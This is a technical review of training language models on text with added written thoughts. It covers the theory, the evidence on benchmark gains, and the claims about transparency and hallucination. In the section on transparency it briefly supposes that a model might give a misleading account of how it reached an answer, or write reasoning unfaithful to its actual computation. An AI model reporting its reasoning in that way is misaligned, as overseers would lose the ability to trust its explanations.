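# Training language models on written thoughts: the evidence for transparent reasoning, fewer hallucinations and greater intelligence

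## What is thought-augmented training, and what is claimed for it?

In thought-augmented training, developers add written thoughts to ordinary documents and train a language model on the result as they would on any other text. The thoughts usually come from an existing model. A thought might be the working for a sum that the document leaves to its reader, a doubt about a claim, or an explanation of why the next sentence follows. Researchers have been trying versions of the method since at least 2024. In *The Superintelligence That Cares About Us*, Henrik Westerberg (2025) claimed that models trained with his version will reason transparently, hallucinate less (present fewer false or unsupported statements as fact), and be more intelligent.

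### How language models learn

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, use the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Written out term by term, it is

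$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[-\log p(x_1) - \log p(x_2 \mid x_1) - \dots - \log p(x_N \mid x_1, \dots, x_{N-1})\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in a sample, $x_1$ is the first token, $x_2$ the second and so on, and the upright bar means "given". A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum. If the model gave it one chance in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. Every token carries the same weight, so a comma counts as much as the answer to an equation. And the model predicts each token only from what stands to its left, which will matter for the question of where to put a thought.

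Developers first apply this loss in pretraining. By 2025, they were pretraining open models on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, according to Wang and colleagues. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and gives it much of its reasoning skill. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) think this order is a weakness, because developers address safety, factuality and reasoning only after pretraining has determined much of what the model can do. Between pretraining and post-training, developers can add mid-training, in which they continue the text prediction on a selected body of data. Mid-training doesn't require them to train a new model from scratch, so it is a convenient stage for testing added thoughts.

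Supervised fine-tuning, one part of post-training, uses the same loss on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts at a task, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. A rule, a person or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. People first obtained it by prompting models to work step by step. Wang and colleagues recount that this raised scores on reasoning tasks but increased the computing time per answer. The developers of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 then used reinforcement learning to encourage long chains of thought, and such models are now called reasoning models.

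Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the typical procedure described in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), the teacher attempts each problem, the researchers keep the solutions that are correct and complete, and the student learns to predict those solutions token by token. The student gains ability from the teacher without solving any problems itself during this process. Thought-augmented training usually involves distillation, because a teacher model writes the thoughts. In *ToW* (short for "thoughts of words"), Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) use the term "distillation" for how they obtain their thoughts. So when a student improves, the cause may be the format of the thoughts, or the student may have learned some of what the teacher knew.

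### Westerberg's proposal

Westerberg calls his version metacognitive training. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict text from its context. He wants the model to learn a joint prediction,

$$P(\text{text}, \text{thinking} \mid \text{context})$$

where "thinking" stands for the running evaluation that a careful reader carries on silently. Published text contains little of it. Authors print the polished result and leave out "the questions, connections, and critiques" through which understanding develops. Nobody can record readers' thoughts directly, so Westerberg would prompt current language models to write them and would interleave the results with the text.

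Westerberg's example is a report of a drug trial in which symptoms fell by 23% in patients who took the drug and by 15% in patients on a placebo. The added thought is that the drug's real effect is only 8%. A good reader does this subtraction without writing it down, and a model trained on the bare report never sees it. A better reader would also ask how many patients took part, because in a small trial a gap of eight percentage points could easily be chance. The value of an added thought therefore depends heavily on who writes it. A student model whose teacher stops at the subtraction gets no practice from that thought in questioning the size of the trial.

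Westerberg calls the proposal "a fundamental architectural shift", which seems too strong, because only the training data has to change. The network and the loss can stay as they are. Once the training text contains thoughts, the ordinary next-token formula covers them too, and the model learns to predict thoughts and text together. The idea is fairly easy to test because an experiment needs only a teacher, a corpus and a standard training run.

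In the abstract, Westerberg presents "transparent reasoning, reduced hallucination, enhanced intelligence" as the aims of the design. Neither the abstract nor his own summaries report an experiment. He also wants each thought to open with fixed declarations, such as "I care deeply about every human being", and expects them to give the model a benevolent character that stays stable as each generation of models helps to train the next.

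The claim about transparency has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that the model writes thoughts people can read, which is almost guaranteed because a model trained on thoughts will tend to write them. The strong reading is that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually determined the answer. The training loss doesn't ensure faithfulness, because it falls when the model writes the thought the teacher would have written, whatever computation inside the network led to the answer.

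Hallucination is easier to define, but a model may hallucinate less because it knows more, because it catches errors before writing them, or because it abstains (declines to answer). A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so any measurement has to count refusals and correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Experimenters measure intelligence more narrowly than the word suggests, as accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, many of them in mathematics, science or programming. A model can have one of the three properties without the others. It might solve more problems while giving a misleading account of how it solved them, or write readable reasoning that goes from a false premise to a false conclusion.

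### Four kinds of training that are easy to confuse

Thought-augmented training is described in the same terms as several other methods, so it is easy to cite a result for one as evidence for another. Westerberg's drug trial can help distinguish them.

In thought-augmented training proper, a teacher inserts the remark about the 8% into the report, and the student learns to predict the remark along with the rest. Tan and colleagues do this in the first phase of their mid-training, computing the loss over both the original words and the thoughts. For the thoughts, the loss measures how closely the student matches the teacher, regardless of whether the remark is true or useful for what follows.

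Another method lets the model write its own thoughts and rewards those that help to predict the text. Cover the next words of the drug report, have the model write a thought, and see whether the thought brings it closer to what the report really says next. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) the model reasons before every next token; a correct prediction earns a positive reward and a miss earns nothing. *RLP* (2025) uses a finer scale. For a thought $c_t$ that stands between the earlier text $x_{<t}$ and the next token $x_t$, the reward is

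$$r_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar{p}$ comes from a slowly updated average of the same network, which scores the token without any thought. A thought that lifts the probability of the real token from 0.1 to 0.4 earns about 1.39, and one that lowers it to 0.05 earns about −0.69. This reward is available at every position in ordinary text, with no need for anyone to check an answer. Tan and colleagues apply the same principle to longer passages: the model writes a thought and then a continuation, and a judge model decides whether the continuation is close enough to the original, for a reward of one or zero.

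Rewarding a model for prediction favours thoughts that anticipate what the author wrote, whether or not it is correct. If the drug report's author ignored the placebo group and announced a breakthrough, a thought that leads to "breakthrough" gets a higher reward than one that leads to the correct objection. This is a limitation if the goal is a more truthful model, though it may rarely matter on text that is mostly accurate.

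An outcome reward needs a question with a checkable answer. For example, if the question is by how many percentage points a drug beat a placebo, and the correct answer is 8, a reply of 8 earns the reward whatever reasoning came before it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) defines such a reward as a single value, 0 or 1, for the whole sequence. It describes a simple way to use the reward, which is to collect responses from the model, discard those with a reward of 0, and fine-tune on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with rewards of this kind.

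Process supervision scores the steps as well. A human or machine checker judges whether the model picked out the figure for the drug, picked out the figure for the placebo, and subtracted correctly. This matters when errors cancel. If a model misreads the two figures as 33 and 25, it still arrives at 8, so an outcome reward gives it full marks, while process supervision marks two steps as wrong. The drawback is the extra work of checking every step.

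A single project may use several of these methods in sequence. Tan and colleagues first train the student by imitation on half of their augmented corpus. On the other half, the teacher marks only where thoughts should go, the student writes them, and the judge model rewards the continuations. Post-training then adds outcome rewards on mathematics questions with integer answers. Judging the effect of the added thoughts alone requires the scores between stages, because the final score reflects the whole pipeline.

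### Thoughts before the text and thoughts after it

Two corpora can contain the same thoughts and still set the model different exercises, depending on where the thoughts stand. If a thought comes before the text it concerns, Westerberg's joint probability splits into

$$P(\text{thinking} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{thinking}, \text{context})$$

and the right-hand factor shows the benefit, since the thought is now part of what the model can use to predict the text. If the thought comes after the text, the same quantity splits into

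$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{thinking} \mid \text{text}, \text{context})$$

and the factor for the text is the one from ordinary training. The thought cannot make those words easier to predict, because it isn't there yet when the model predicts them. Mathematically the two products are equal. For a model that works from left to right, a thought in front is preparation and a thought behind is commentary.

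Xu and colleagues insert thoughts before single words. In one of their examples, a lunch begins at noon and lasts two hours, and the thought adds two hours to noon just before the text gives the time as 2 pm. Wang and colleagues append one long thought to the end of each document. Westerberg puts each thought after the passage it comments on, but because he interleaves thoughts with the text, a comment on one passage also comes before the next. The remark about the 8% cannot help the model predict the placebo figure, but it can help with the sentence after that if the report goes on to call the benefit modest.

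Commentary might improve a model's writing even when no text follows it. The same parameters produce both the text and the comments, so practice at judging text could change how the model writes. Tan and colleagues report gains of this sort in mathematics. They call the reasoning before an answer "pre-thinking" and the reasoning after it "post-thinking". Their post-thinking ends with a judgment of whether the answer is safe or correct, or of how confident the model is in it. Developers can use this judgment to choose among several answers or to withhold one.

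The text the teacher can see when it writes a thought matters, as does the thought's position. Xu and colleagues show their teacher only the words before the gap, so it has to work out the next word and cannot copy it. Tan and colleagues give theirs a whole passage to insert thoughts into, so a thought can draw on later words. A student that learns from such thoughts may see hints that it will not have when it writes on its own. This worry applies mainly to the imitation phase, because in the reinforcement learning that follows, the student writes its thoughts from the preceding text alone.

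A thought's position also matters for transparency. A thought that comes after an answer cannot have caused it, though it may still describe the cause accurately, or it may be a plausible story that fits the answer. If the thought comes first, it could have shaped the answer, and experiments can test whether it did.

### Three grades of support

Claims about thought-augmented training may rest on an argument alone, on indirect evidence, or on a direct test. Westerberg, for example, argues that if text omits the evaluation that careful readers perform, a model trained on that evaluation should learn to perform it. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or whether a cheaper method would work as well.

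Indirect evidence comes from experiments on models that learned in some other way, especially reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. If such a model hallucinates more or less than its base model, the result bears on added thoughts only to the extent that the cause is the same in both cases. It may not be, because the reasoning model developed its chain of thought while being rewarded for correct answers, whereas a model trained on added thoughts copied a teacher's reasoning without that reward.

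To test a claim directly, researchers train one model on text with added thoughts and another on the same kind of text without them, then measure the property the claim concerns. Because thoughts make a text longer, the researchers must choose between two valid comparisons that test different things. In a token-matched comparison, both models train on the same number of tokens, so the model without thoughts sees more documents. If the researchers match the documents instead, the model with thoughts trains on more tokens.

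Tan and colleagues use a teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, to write thoughts for a student with 8 billion parameters, about one-fifteenth the teacher's size. Some of any gain could come from the teacher's knowledge, and other writing by the same teacher might have produced that part of the gain too. Training a control group on text the teacher has rewritten, without thoughts, would help to test this.

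This report grades the support for each claim separately. Xu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues each tested directly whether added thoughts raise benchmark scores. A higher mathematics score is not even indirect evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful, which would have to be measured separately on the same models. None of the three groups used Westerberg's own recipe, which begins each thought with fixed declarations, so their results are evidence about the general method more than about his version.

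## Why might written-out reasoning help a model learn?

Some tokens are correct and worth learning but very hard to predict. Wang and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence document about the largest positive integer $n$ for which $n + 10$ divides $n^3 + 100$. The answer, 890, comes straight after the word "is", so a model has to predict it from the two expressions without seeing any of the working.

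The working takes a few lines. Because $n^3 + 1000 = (n+10)(n^2 - 10n + 100)$,

$$n^3 + 100 = (n+10)(n^2 - 10n + 100) - 900$$

The product on the right is always a multiple of $n + 10$, so $n + 10$ divides the left side exactly when it divides 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900 itself, so the largest $n$ satisfies $n + 10 = 900$, which gives $n = 890$. The token "890" is easy to predict once $n + 10 = 900$ has been written out.

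A model could instead memorise the sentence. But if someone changes the 100 to 200, a model relying on memory would still answer 890, while the same algebra leaves a remainder of −800 and gives 790. Wang and colleagues argue similarly that a model of limited capacity may learn such a token only by memorising it, which doesn't generalise. Their teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote a 1,054-token explanation of the 890, including a check of the answer.

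The example fits their own training method imperfectly. They append the thought to the document, so the student still has to predict the first "890" without help, and when the number comes up again in the derivation, the student can copy it from above. The student does get practice in writing derivations, which should help later, when a question comes first and the student can reason before answering.

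### Text as the visible part of a longer thought

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, turn the intuition into a probability model. They treat a text $x$ as the compressed result of a thought $z$ that the author had and left out. The thought is a latent variable, meaning something that shapes the data without appearing in it. To get the probability of the text alone, one adds up over all the thoughts that could have led to it:

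$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(x \mid z)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only two thoughts could precede "890". The writer works through the algebra with probability 0.3, in which case "890" follows with probability 0.9. Otherwise the writer guesses, and "890" follows with probability 0.01. The overall probability of "890" is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.277$. Even a perfect model of this writer has a loss of about 1.28 on the answer if it sees the sentence without the thought. When the algebra is written out before the answer, the loss falls to 0.11.

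Adding the thought raises the total loss slightly, to 1.31, because the model now has to predict the derivation too, which adds 1.20. Adding a thought can never lower the total loss, because $p(x)$ already includes the contribution of every thought, so a text together with one particular thought can't be more probable than the text alone. If thoughts make a text easier to learn, the reason must be that a network can compute or learn several small steps more easily than one large one, which the formula by itself doesn't show.

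It does show why a teacher can supply plausible thoughts. By Bayes' rule, once we see that the text reads "890", the probability that the writer did the algebra rises from 0.3 to $0.27 / 0.277$, or about 0.97. Explaining a finished text is easier than producing it, because the text rules out most of the thoughts that would have led to a different one. Ruan and colleagues therefore prompt GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to fill in the missing background knowledge and derivations between consecutive passages. They place each thought before or after its passage at random, so that the student learns both to use thoughts and to infer them.

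The thoughts GPT-4o-mini writes are only a substitute for the author's, and nobody can compare the two. This hardly matters for algebra with one natural derivation, but it matters more for a news report, because many trains of thought could have produced the same words.

### What a model with a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a transformer is good at work it can do in parallel. It is worse at calculations in which each step depends on the result of the one before, because the number of layers limits how many such steps it can do before it must output a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back as input and continue the calculation from the first layer.

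*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise with logic circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. In the paper's construction, the transformer writes one token per gate. To find a gate's value, it looks up the gate's inputs among the input bits and the tokens it has already written. A chain of $T$ tokens is therefore enough for any circuit of $T$ gates (for $T$ polynomial in the input length), even if each gate depends on the one before it.

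How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length relative to the input. Without one, a transformer seems limited to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results point this way. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses longer and longer chains. A number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length (about ten for a thousand tokens) adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where it would help. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time with a fixed amount of memory. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in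 P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model that many times is probably impractical. Their constructions also use idealised attention and a slightly modified network.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies the problems closest to school mathematics, which are arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime. It shows that if TC⁰ differs from a larger class called NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can give the answers directly at every input length. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. When the model can write out its working in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers of constant width are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations.

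These proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might still fail to find them. Feng and colleagues' experiments are encouraging on that point. Transformers trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on enough worked solutions learned to write complete solutions, even for inputs longer than any in training.

A more serious restriction for thought-augmented training is that the model has the extra power only while it is writing. Li and colleagues trained some small transformers on answers alone, some to also predict the intermediate results as extra labels without receiving them as input, and some to write out the intermediate results and read them back. On a task that required combining a long series of reorderings of five objects, only the models that wrote out their steps did well. Without the steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%,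 the same as guessing among five options. So the expressive-power theorems don't apply to a model that trains on thoughts but then answers immediately. If its answers improve, the cause must be something else, such as knowledge it picked up from the thoughts.

### Learning the parity of eight bits

The parity problem shows how intermediate steps can help a model learn, as distinct from helping it compute. The task is to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The string 10110101 has five ones, so the answer is odd. Knowing only seven of the eight bits tells you nothing about the answer, because the remaining bit can make it odd or even. A model that answers in a single step has to get 256 possible inputs right, and changing any one of an input's eight bits reverses the answer.

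With a running total, where 1 means "odd so far" and 0 means "even so far", the work looks like this:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each total depends only on the previous total and the current bit. The total flips if the bit is 1 and stays the same if the bit is 0, so the rule has four cases.

Li and colleagues found that, in practice, a transformer with one layer could solve parity in this plain form without any intermediate steps. Theorists who study learning use a harder version that hides which bits count. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) gives an example with eight relevant bits hidden among sixteen. There are 12,870 ways to choose the eight bits, and the learner sees only strings and answers. A guess that gets seven of the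 eight positions right agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all strings, the same as a guess that gets none right. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a method of small adjustments that needs some sign that a guess is getting closer, and this problem provides almost none.

Now suppose every example also gives the running total of the relevant bits after the first two, the first three, and so on up to all eight. The learner can find the first pair by checking 120 possibilities. Each later total depends on the previous total and one new bit, so the learner has fourteen bits to check for the next total, thirteen for the one after, and so on. It checks at most 189 candidates in all, and can tell at each stage whether it has found the right one.

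The published proofs arrange the sub-results as a tree, with parities of pairs at the bottom and parities of larger groups above them. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied the task of computing the parity of a hidden half of a string of $d$ bits. They proved that a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, can learn the task with sub-results in a number of updates polynomial in $d$. Without sub-results, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on 32-bit strings. It learned the task easily with sub-results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

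Wies and colleagues also extended the result to every problem in P, treating the value of each gate in a suitable circuit as one step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these problems from questions and answers alone. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for training on reasoning. However, someone must supply all the gate values, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few steps would bring a similar advantage.

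Errors can also accumulate, because the model is trained with correct earlier steps but in use has to build on its own. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. Seven steps with a 1% error rate each therefore give a wrong answer at most 7% of the time. For a derivation of a thousand steps, this bound guarantees 90% accuracy only if the average error rate per step is at most 0.01%.

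Kim and Suzuki got a more dramatic result with a one-layer transformer, which learns the hidden parity in a single update when every training example includes the correct steps. They had built the parity of two bits into the network beforehand, so it only had to learn which positions to combine. They point out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, solves hidden parity from a number of examples proportional to $d$, so the examples contain enough information even without the steps. In this case, the steps compensate for a weakness of gradient descent.

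Seeing the reasoning steps may also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up a general framework for comparing learners that see the whole chain with learners that see only prompts and answers. Within that framework, *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the chain's length if learners see the chain, but often must if they see only answers.

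### From derivations to commentary

The learning theorems assume correct steps that lead to an answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) counts the whole output as wrong if any token in the chain is wrong. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the guarantee for learning from a single thinker requires that one fixed procedure, chosen before the examples are drawn, generates all the chains. The thoughts in an augmented corpus don't meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues' teacher generates text with some randomness, so it may explain the same document differently on another run, and it can skip steps or make mistakes.

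Prystawski, Li and Goodman, in "Why think step by step?", offer a looser account that may suit ordinary prose better. As *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) summarises it, a chain of thought works by moving through a network of related meanings, from what the model has learned and what the prompt contains to the answer. A model asked which sea the river through Vienna flows into might go from Vienna to the Danube, then to the Black Sea. Kim and Suzuki cite a related result by Zhu and colleagues, in which a one-layer transformer that had learned to go from A to B and from B to C could not go directly from A to C. On this account, a step helps if it connects what the model has to what it needs, so the reasoning need not be a complete derivation, though there must still be an answer to reach.

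Much of the web contains no answer that a thought could lead to. One of Wang and colleagues' documents reports that scientists in Papua New Guinea have rediscovered the black-naped pheasant pigeon, last seen about 140 years earlier. The teacher's thought restates the article, discusses whether the bird is important to its ecosystem, and suggests that it may be flightless, on the grounds that pheasants usually are and "pigeons are flightless too". A student that learns to predict this thought becomes more likely to write that pigeons can't fly. Such commentary might still help a student, for example by supplying background knowledge or practice in questioning a text, but the theorems give no reason to expect it. The thought has about the same weight in the loss as the derivation of 890, since it is 1,059 tokens long, five more than the derivation.

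## Do models become more capable when thoughts are added to their training text?

In most experiments, models trained on text with added thoughts scored higher than models trained on plain text, sometimes by a wide margin, and the gains were largest in mathematics. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the thoughts themselves, because adding them also changes how many documents the model trains on, how much mathematics it trains on and whose writing it learns to imitate.

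### Training from scratch

Wang and colleagues ran the largest direct test. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from mathematical and educational web pages. They trained one on the pages as they were and the other on pages with a thought appended to each. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model about the same size as the two being trained, generated the thoughts. The researchers gave it up to 2,000 tokens of a page, let it generate up to 8,000 tokens about it, and instructed it to write an expert's in-depth thought process and skip trivial details.

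Both models were then tested on five benchmarks. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more options per question. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B for comparison.

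| Benchmark | Plain text (100 billion tokens) | Text with thoughts (100 billion tokens) | LLaMA-3.1-8B (15 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.2 | 50.1 | 47.0 |
| MATH | 9.1 | 21.8 | 14.1 |
| BoolQ | 66.5 | 75.0 | 83.5 |
| MMLU | 26.2 | 46.7 | 57.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10.3 | 26.2 | 31.8 |
| Average | 26.2 | 43.9 | 46.8 |

For the first 20 billion tokens the two models scored about the same. After that the model with thoughts pulled ahead, and the gap was still widening at the end. Wang and colleagues estimate that thoughts cut the training tokens needed for a given score by a factor of three. Their model also came close to LLaMA-3.1-8B's average with 1/150 of the data, though this is less impressive because their corpus leans heavily towards mathematics. LLaMA-3.1-8B still leads by about 11 points on MMLU and 8.5 on BoolQ, where general knowledge and reading matter more.

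The difference grew when they fine-tuned both models on the same 2 billion tokens of solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the plain model then scored 33.8% and the model with thoughts 82.4%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school contest, the scores were 1.0% and 35.2%. Some of this advantage probably comes from the similarity between the added thoughts and the fine-tuning set. Qwen3-8B writes long chains of thought much as DeepSeek-R1 does, so the model with thoughts had already spent most of its pretraining on text like the fine-tuning set, which was new to the plain model.

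### What the token count leaves out

Both models trained on the same number of tokens. Because thoughts took up about two-thirds of the augmented corpus, the plain model saw about three times as many documents, but it still performed worse despite the greater variety. This is the right comparison for a developer who already has a teacher model and is limited by training compute.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer runs out of documents. They limited both models to the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with a training budget of 40 billion tokens. The plain model trained on the text about four times, while the other trained on it once with thoughts added. The plain model averaged 16.6% on the five benchmarks and scored 6.7% on GSM8K, compared with 32.6% and 30.5% for the model trained with thoughts. The relative gain was larger than when the plain model trained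 on fresh text instead of repeated text.

Neither comparison includes the compute used to generate the thoughts. Generating enough of them for 100 billion training tokens took about 20,000 hours on A100 chips. Training an 8-billion-parameter student took about a week on 32 newer and faster chips, or roughly 5,400 chip-hours. Generating the thoughts therefore probably took at least as much compute as the training run they were meant to make more efficient. A developer can reuse the same augmented corpus to train many models, but if only one model is being trained, a fair comparison would give the run without thoughts a much larger compute budget.

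A bigger omission is that the factor of three counts the tokens the student reads but not those used to train the teacher. Wang and colleagues cite the Qwen3 family among the models pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens, and its developers then trained it further to reason. A student that reads Qwen3-8B's thoughts has indirect access to all of that training. For instance, a thought may explain a fact about divisibility using the remainder theorem when the page never mentions the theorem. Although the omission hardly matters to a company that already owns a good teacher, it matters a great deal for the claim that learning to think makes a model more intelligent, because the student could be improving as it would from reading a better textbook.

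Adding thoughts also changes the mix of subjects in the training text. In a sample of 20,000 web documents, the teacher's thoughts were longest for mathematics and physics, and about 50% longer for documents that required advanced reasoning than for those that required none. An augmented corpus therefore has a larger share of its tokens in difficult technical pages. Wang and colleagues count this as a benefit, because nobody has to select those pages by hand. But the change in mix could also explain the gain in capability. Training a model on a plain corpus with extra mathematics pages would show how much of the gain comes from the mix alone.

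Some of the improvement may come from how answers are scored. A program looks for the final answer in the model's output and marks the question wrong if it finds no valid one. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. In the experiment with limited documents, the plain model scored 12.8%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the program could read. A model that has read billions of tokens of thoughts, most of which work towards a conclusion, may be better at finishing with an answer, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could account for much of the gap on MMLU, but it is a less convincing explanation for the jump from 19.2% to 50.1% on GSM8K, where readable answers are numbers and lucky guesses are rare.

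### Adding thoughts to a model that already exists

Most developers would add thoughts during mid-training, after the model has already trained on a broad range of text. Wang and colleagues tried this on three open base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of text with thoughts, then fine-tuned it on 350,000 solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In their main results, they compare these models with ones that were only fine-tuned. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thoughts, because training on 100 billion extra tokens might help even if the text contained no thoughts.

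An appendix includes the missing control for one model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, trained on fewer tokens (40 billion). All three versions in the table below received the same final fine-tuning. LiveCodeBench and HumanEval test programming, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and JEEBench is based on the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Plain text, then fine-tuning | Text with thoughts, then fine-tuning |
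|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval | 45.7 | 36.0 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.9 | 5.7 | 18.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.8 | 34.0 | 37.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8 | 45.5 | 52.3 |
| JEEBench | 26.6 | 26.5 | 36.0 |

Mid-training on plain text barely improved the model at mathematics and science and made it worse at programming, while mid-training on text with thoughts raised every score. This is probably the best-controlled result in the paper, because both versions started from the same model, trained on the same number of tokens and finished with the same examples. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the thoughts from that of the teacher's knowledge. The model continued to improve when trained on more tokens with thoughts, reaching 75.5% on MATH-500 and 18.6% on the AIME after 100 billion.

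The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained much less. Its MATH-500 score rose from 89.0% to 92.5%, its LiveCodeBench score stayed level, and its score on problems from HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, fell from 28.0% to 25.0%. Wang and colleagues think the Llama models gained more because their pretraining included less text that calls for reasoning.

Tan and colleagues found the same contrast, but sharper. They tested both stages of their mid-training, first imitation of the teacher's thoughts and then reinforcement learning, on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and the competition problem sets Olympiad and AMC23. The table shows percentages for two base models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and the averages cover all five benchmarks.

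| Training | Llama-3 GSM8K | Llama-3 average | Qwen3 GSM8K | Qwen3 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90.7 | 59.0 |
| Plain text | 15.6 | 10.0 | 82.2 | 47.4 |
| Text with thoughts | 40.8 | 22.2 | 63.9 | 42.9 |
| Text with thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 33.9 | 89.1 | 59.5 |

The Qwen3 averages here are computed from the five scores because the averages that Tan and colleagues print don't match their columns. For Llama-3, the averages in their table match its columns, but their text gives lower averages of about 12.5% with thoughts and 19.0% after reinforcement learning.

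The Llama-3 models in the second and third rows trained on the same number of tokens, 10.5 billion, and the average more than doubled when the text included thoughts. The advantage lasted through post-training, in which Tan and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers to mathematics questions. Afterwards, the model trained on plain text averaged 16.5%, the one trained on text with added thoughts averaged 34.8%, and the one that went through both stages of mid-training averaged 38.4%.

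The base model that Tan and colleagues used could evidently solve far more school problems than its starting score of 1.2% on GSM8K suggests. They call it Llama-3-8B in some places and Llama-3.1-8B in others, so it is the same as, or closely related to, the LLaMA-3.1-8B that scored 47.0% when Wang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt. It seems to have lacked the habit of answering a question with some working and a clear final answer. Even after training on thoughts, it scored 40.8%, which is below the score with five examples, so much of the gain at that stage may be ability that the model already had but had not been showing.

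That explanation doesn't account for the 67.0% after reinforcement learning, which is well above the score reached with examples. But the published results include no run in which the plain-text model received the same reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether the thoughts were a necessary preparation or whether the rewards alone would have produced most of the gain. The gain on science questions was modest. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options earns 25%, the Llama model scored 22.0% after training on plain text, 29.8% with thoughts and 31.7% after reinforcement learning.

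Qwen3-8B began as a much stronger model, and mid-training harmed it. Plain text lowered its GSM8K score by more than 8 points, and text with thoughts lowered it by nearly 27. On GPQA-Diamond, training on text with thoughts gave a higher score than training on plain text (34.1% against 30.9%), but the base model scored 38.8%. A thousand steps of reinforcement learning then reversed almost all of the decline in mathematics and raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 42.5%. The final average was half a point above the base model's.

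The difference is most likely due to what each model had been trained on beforehand. Tan and colleagues chose Llama-3 for their main experiments because it hadn't gone through mid-training, which made comparisons cleaner. A model already trained on good worked solutions has little to learn from a teacher's remarks on web pages, and may lose some of its skill by imitating them. If so, the large improvements in these papers (more than threefold in Tan and colleagues' case) apply to models whose earlier training included little written reasoning, and a current base model is unlikely to improve as much.

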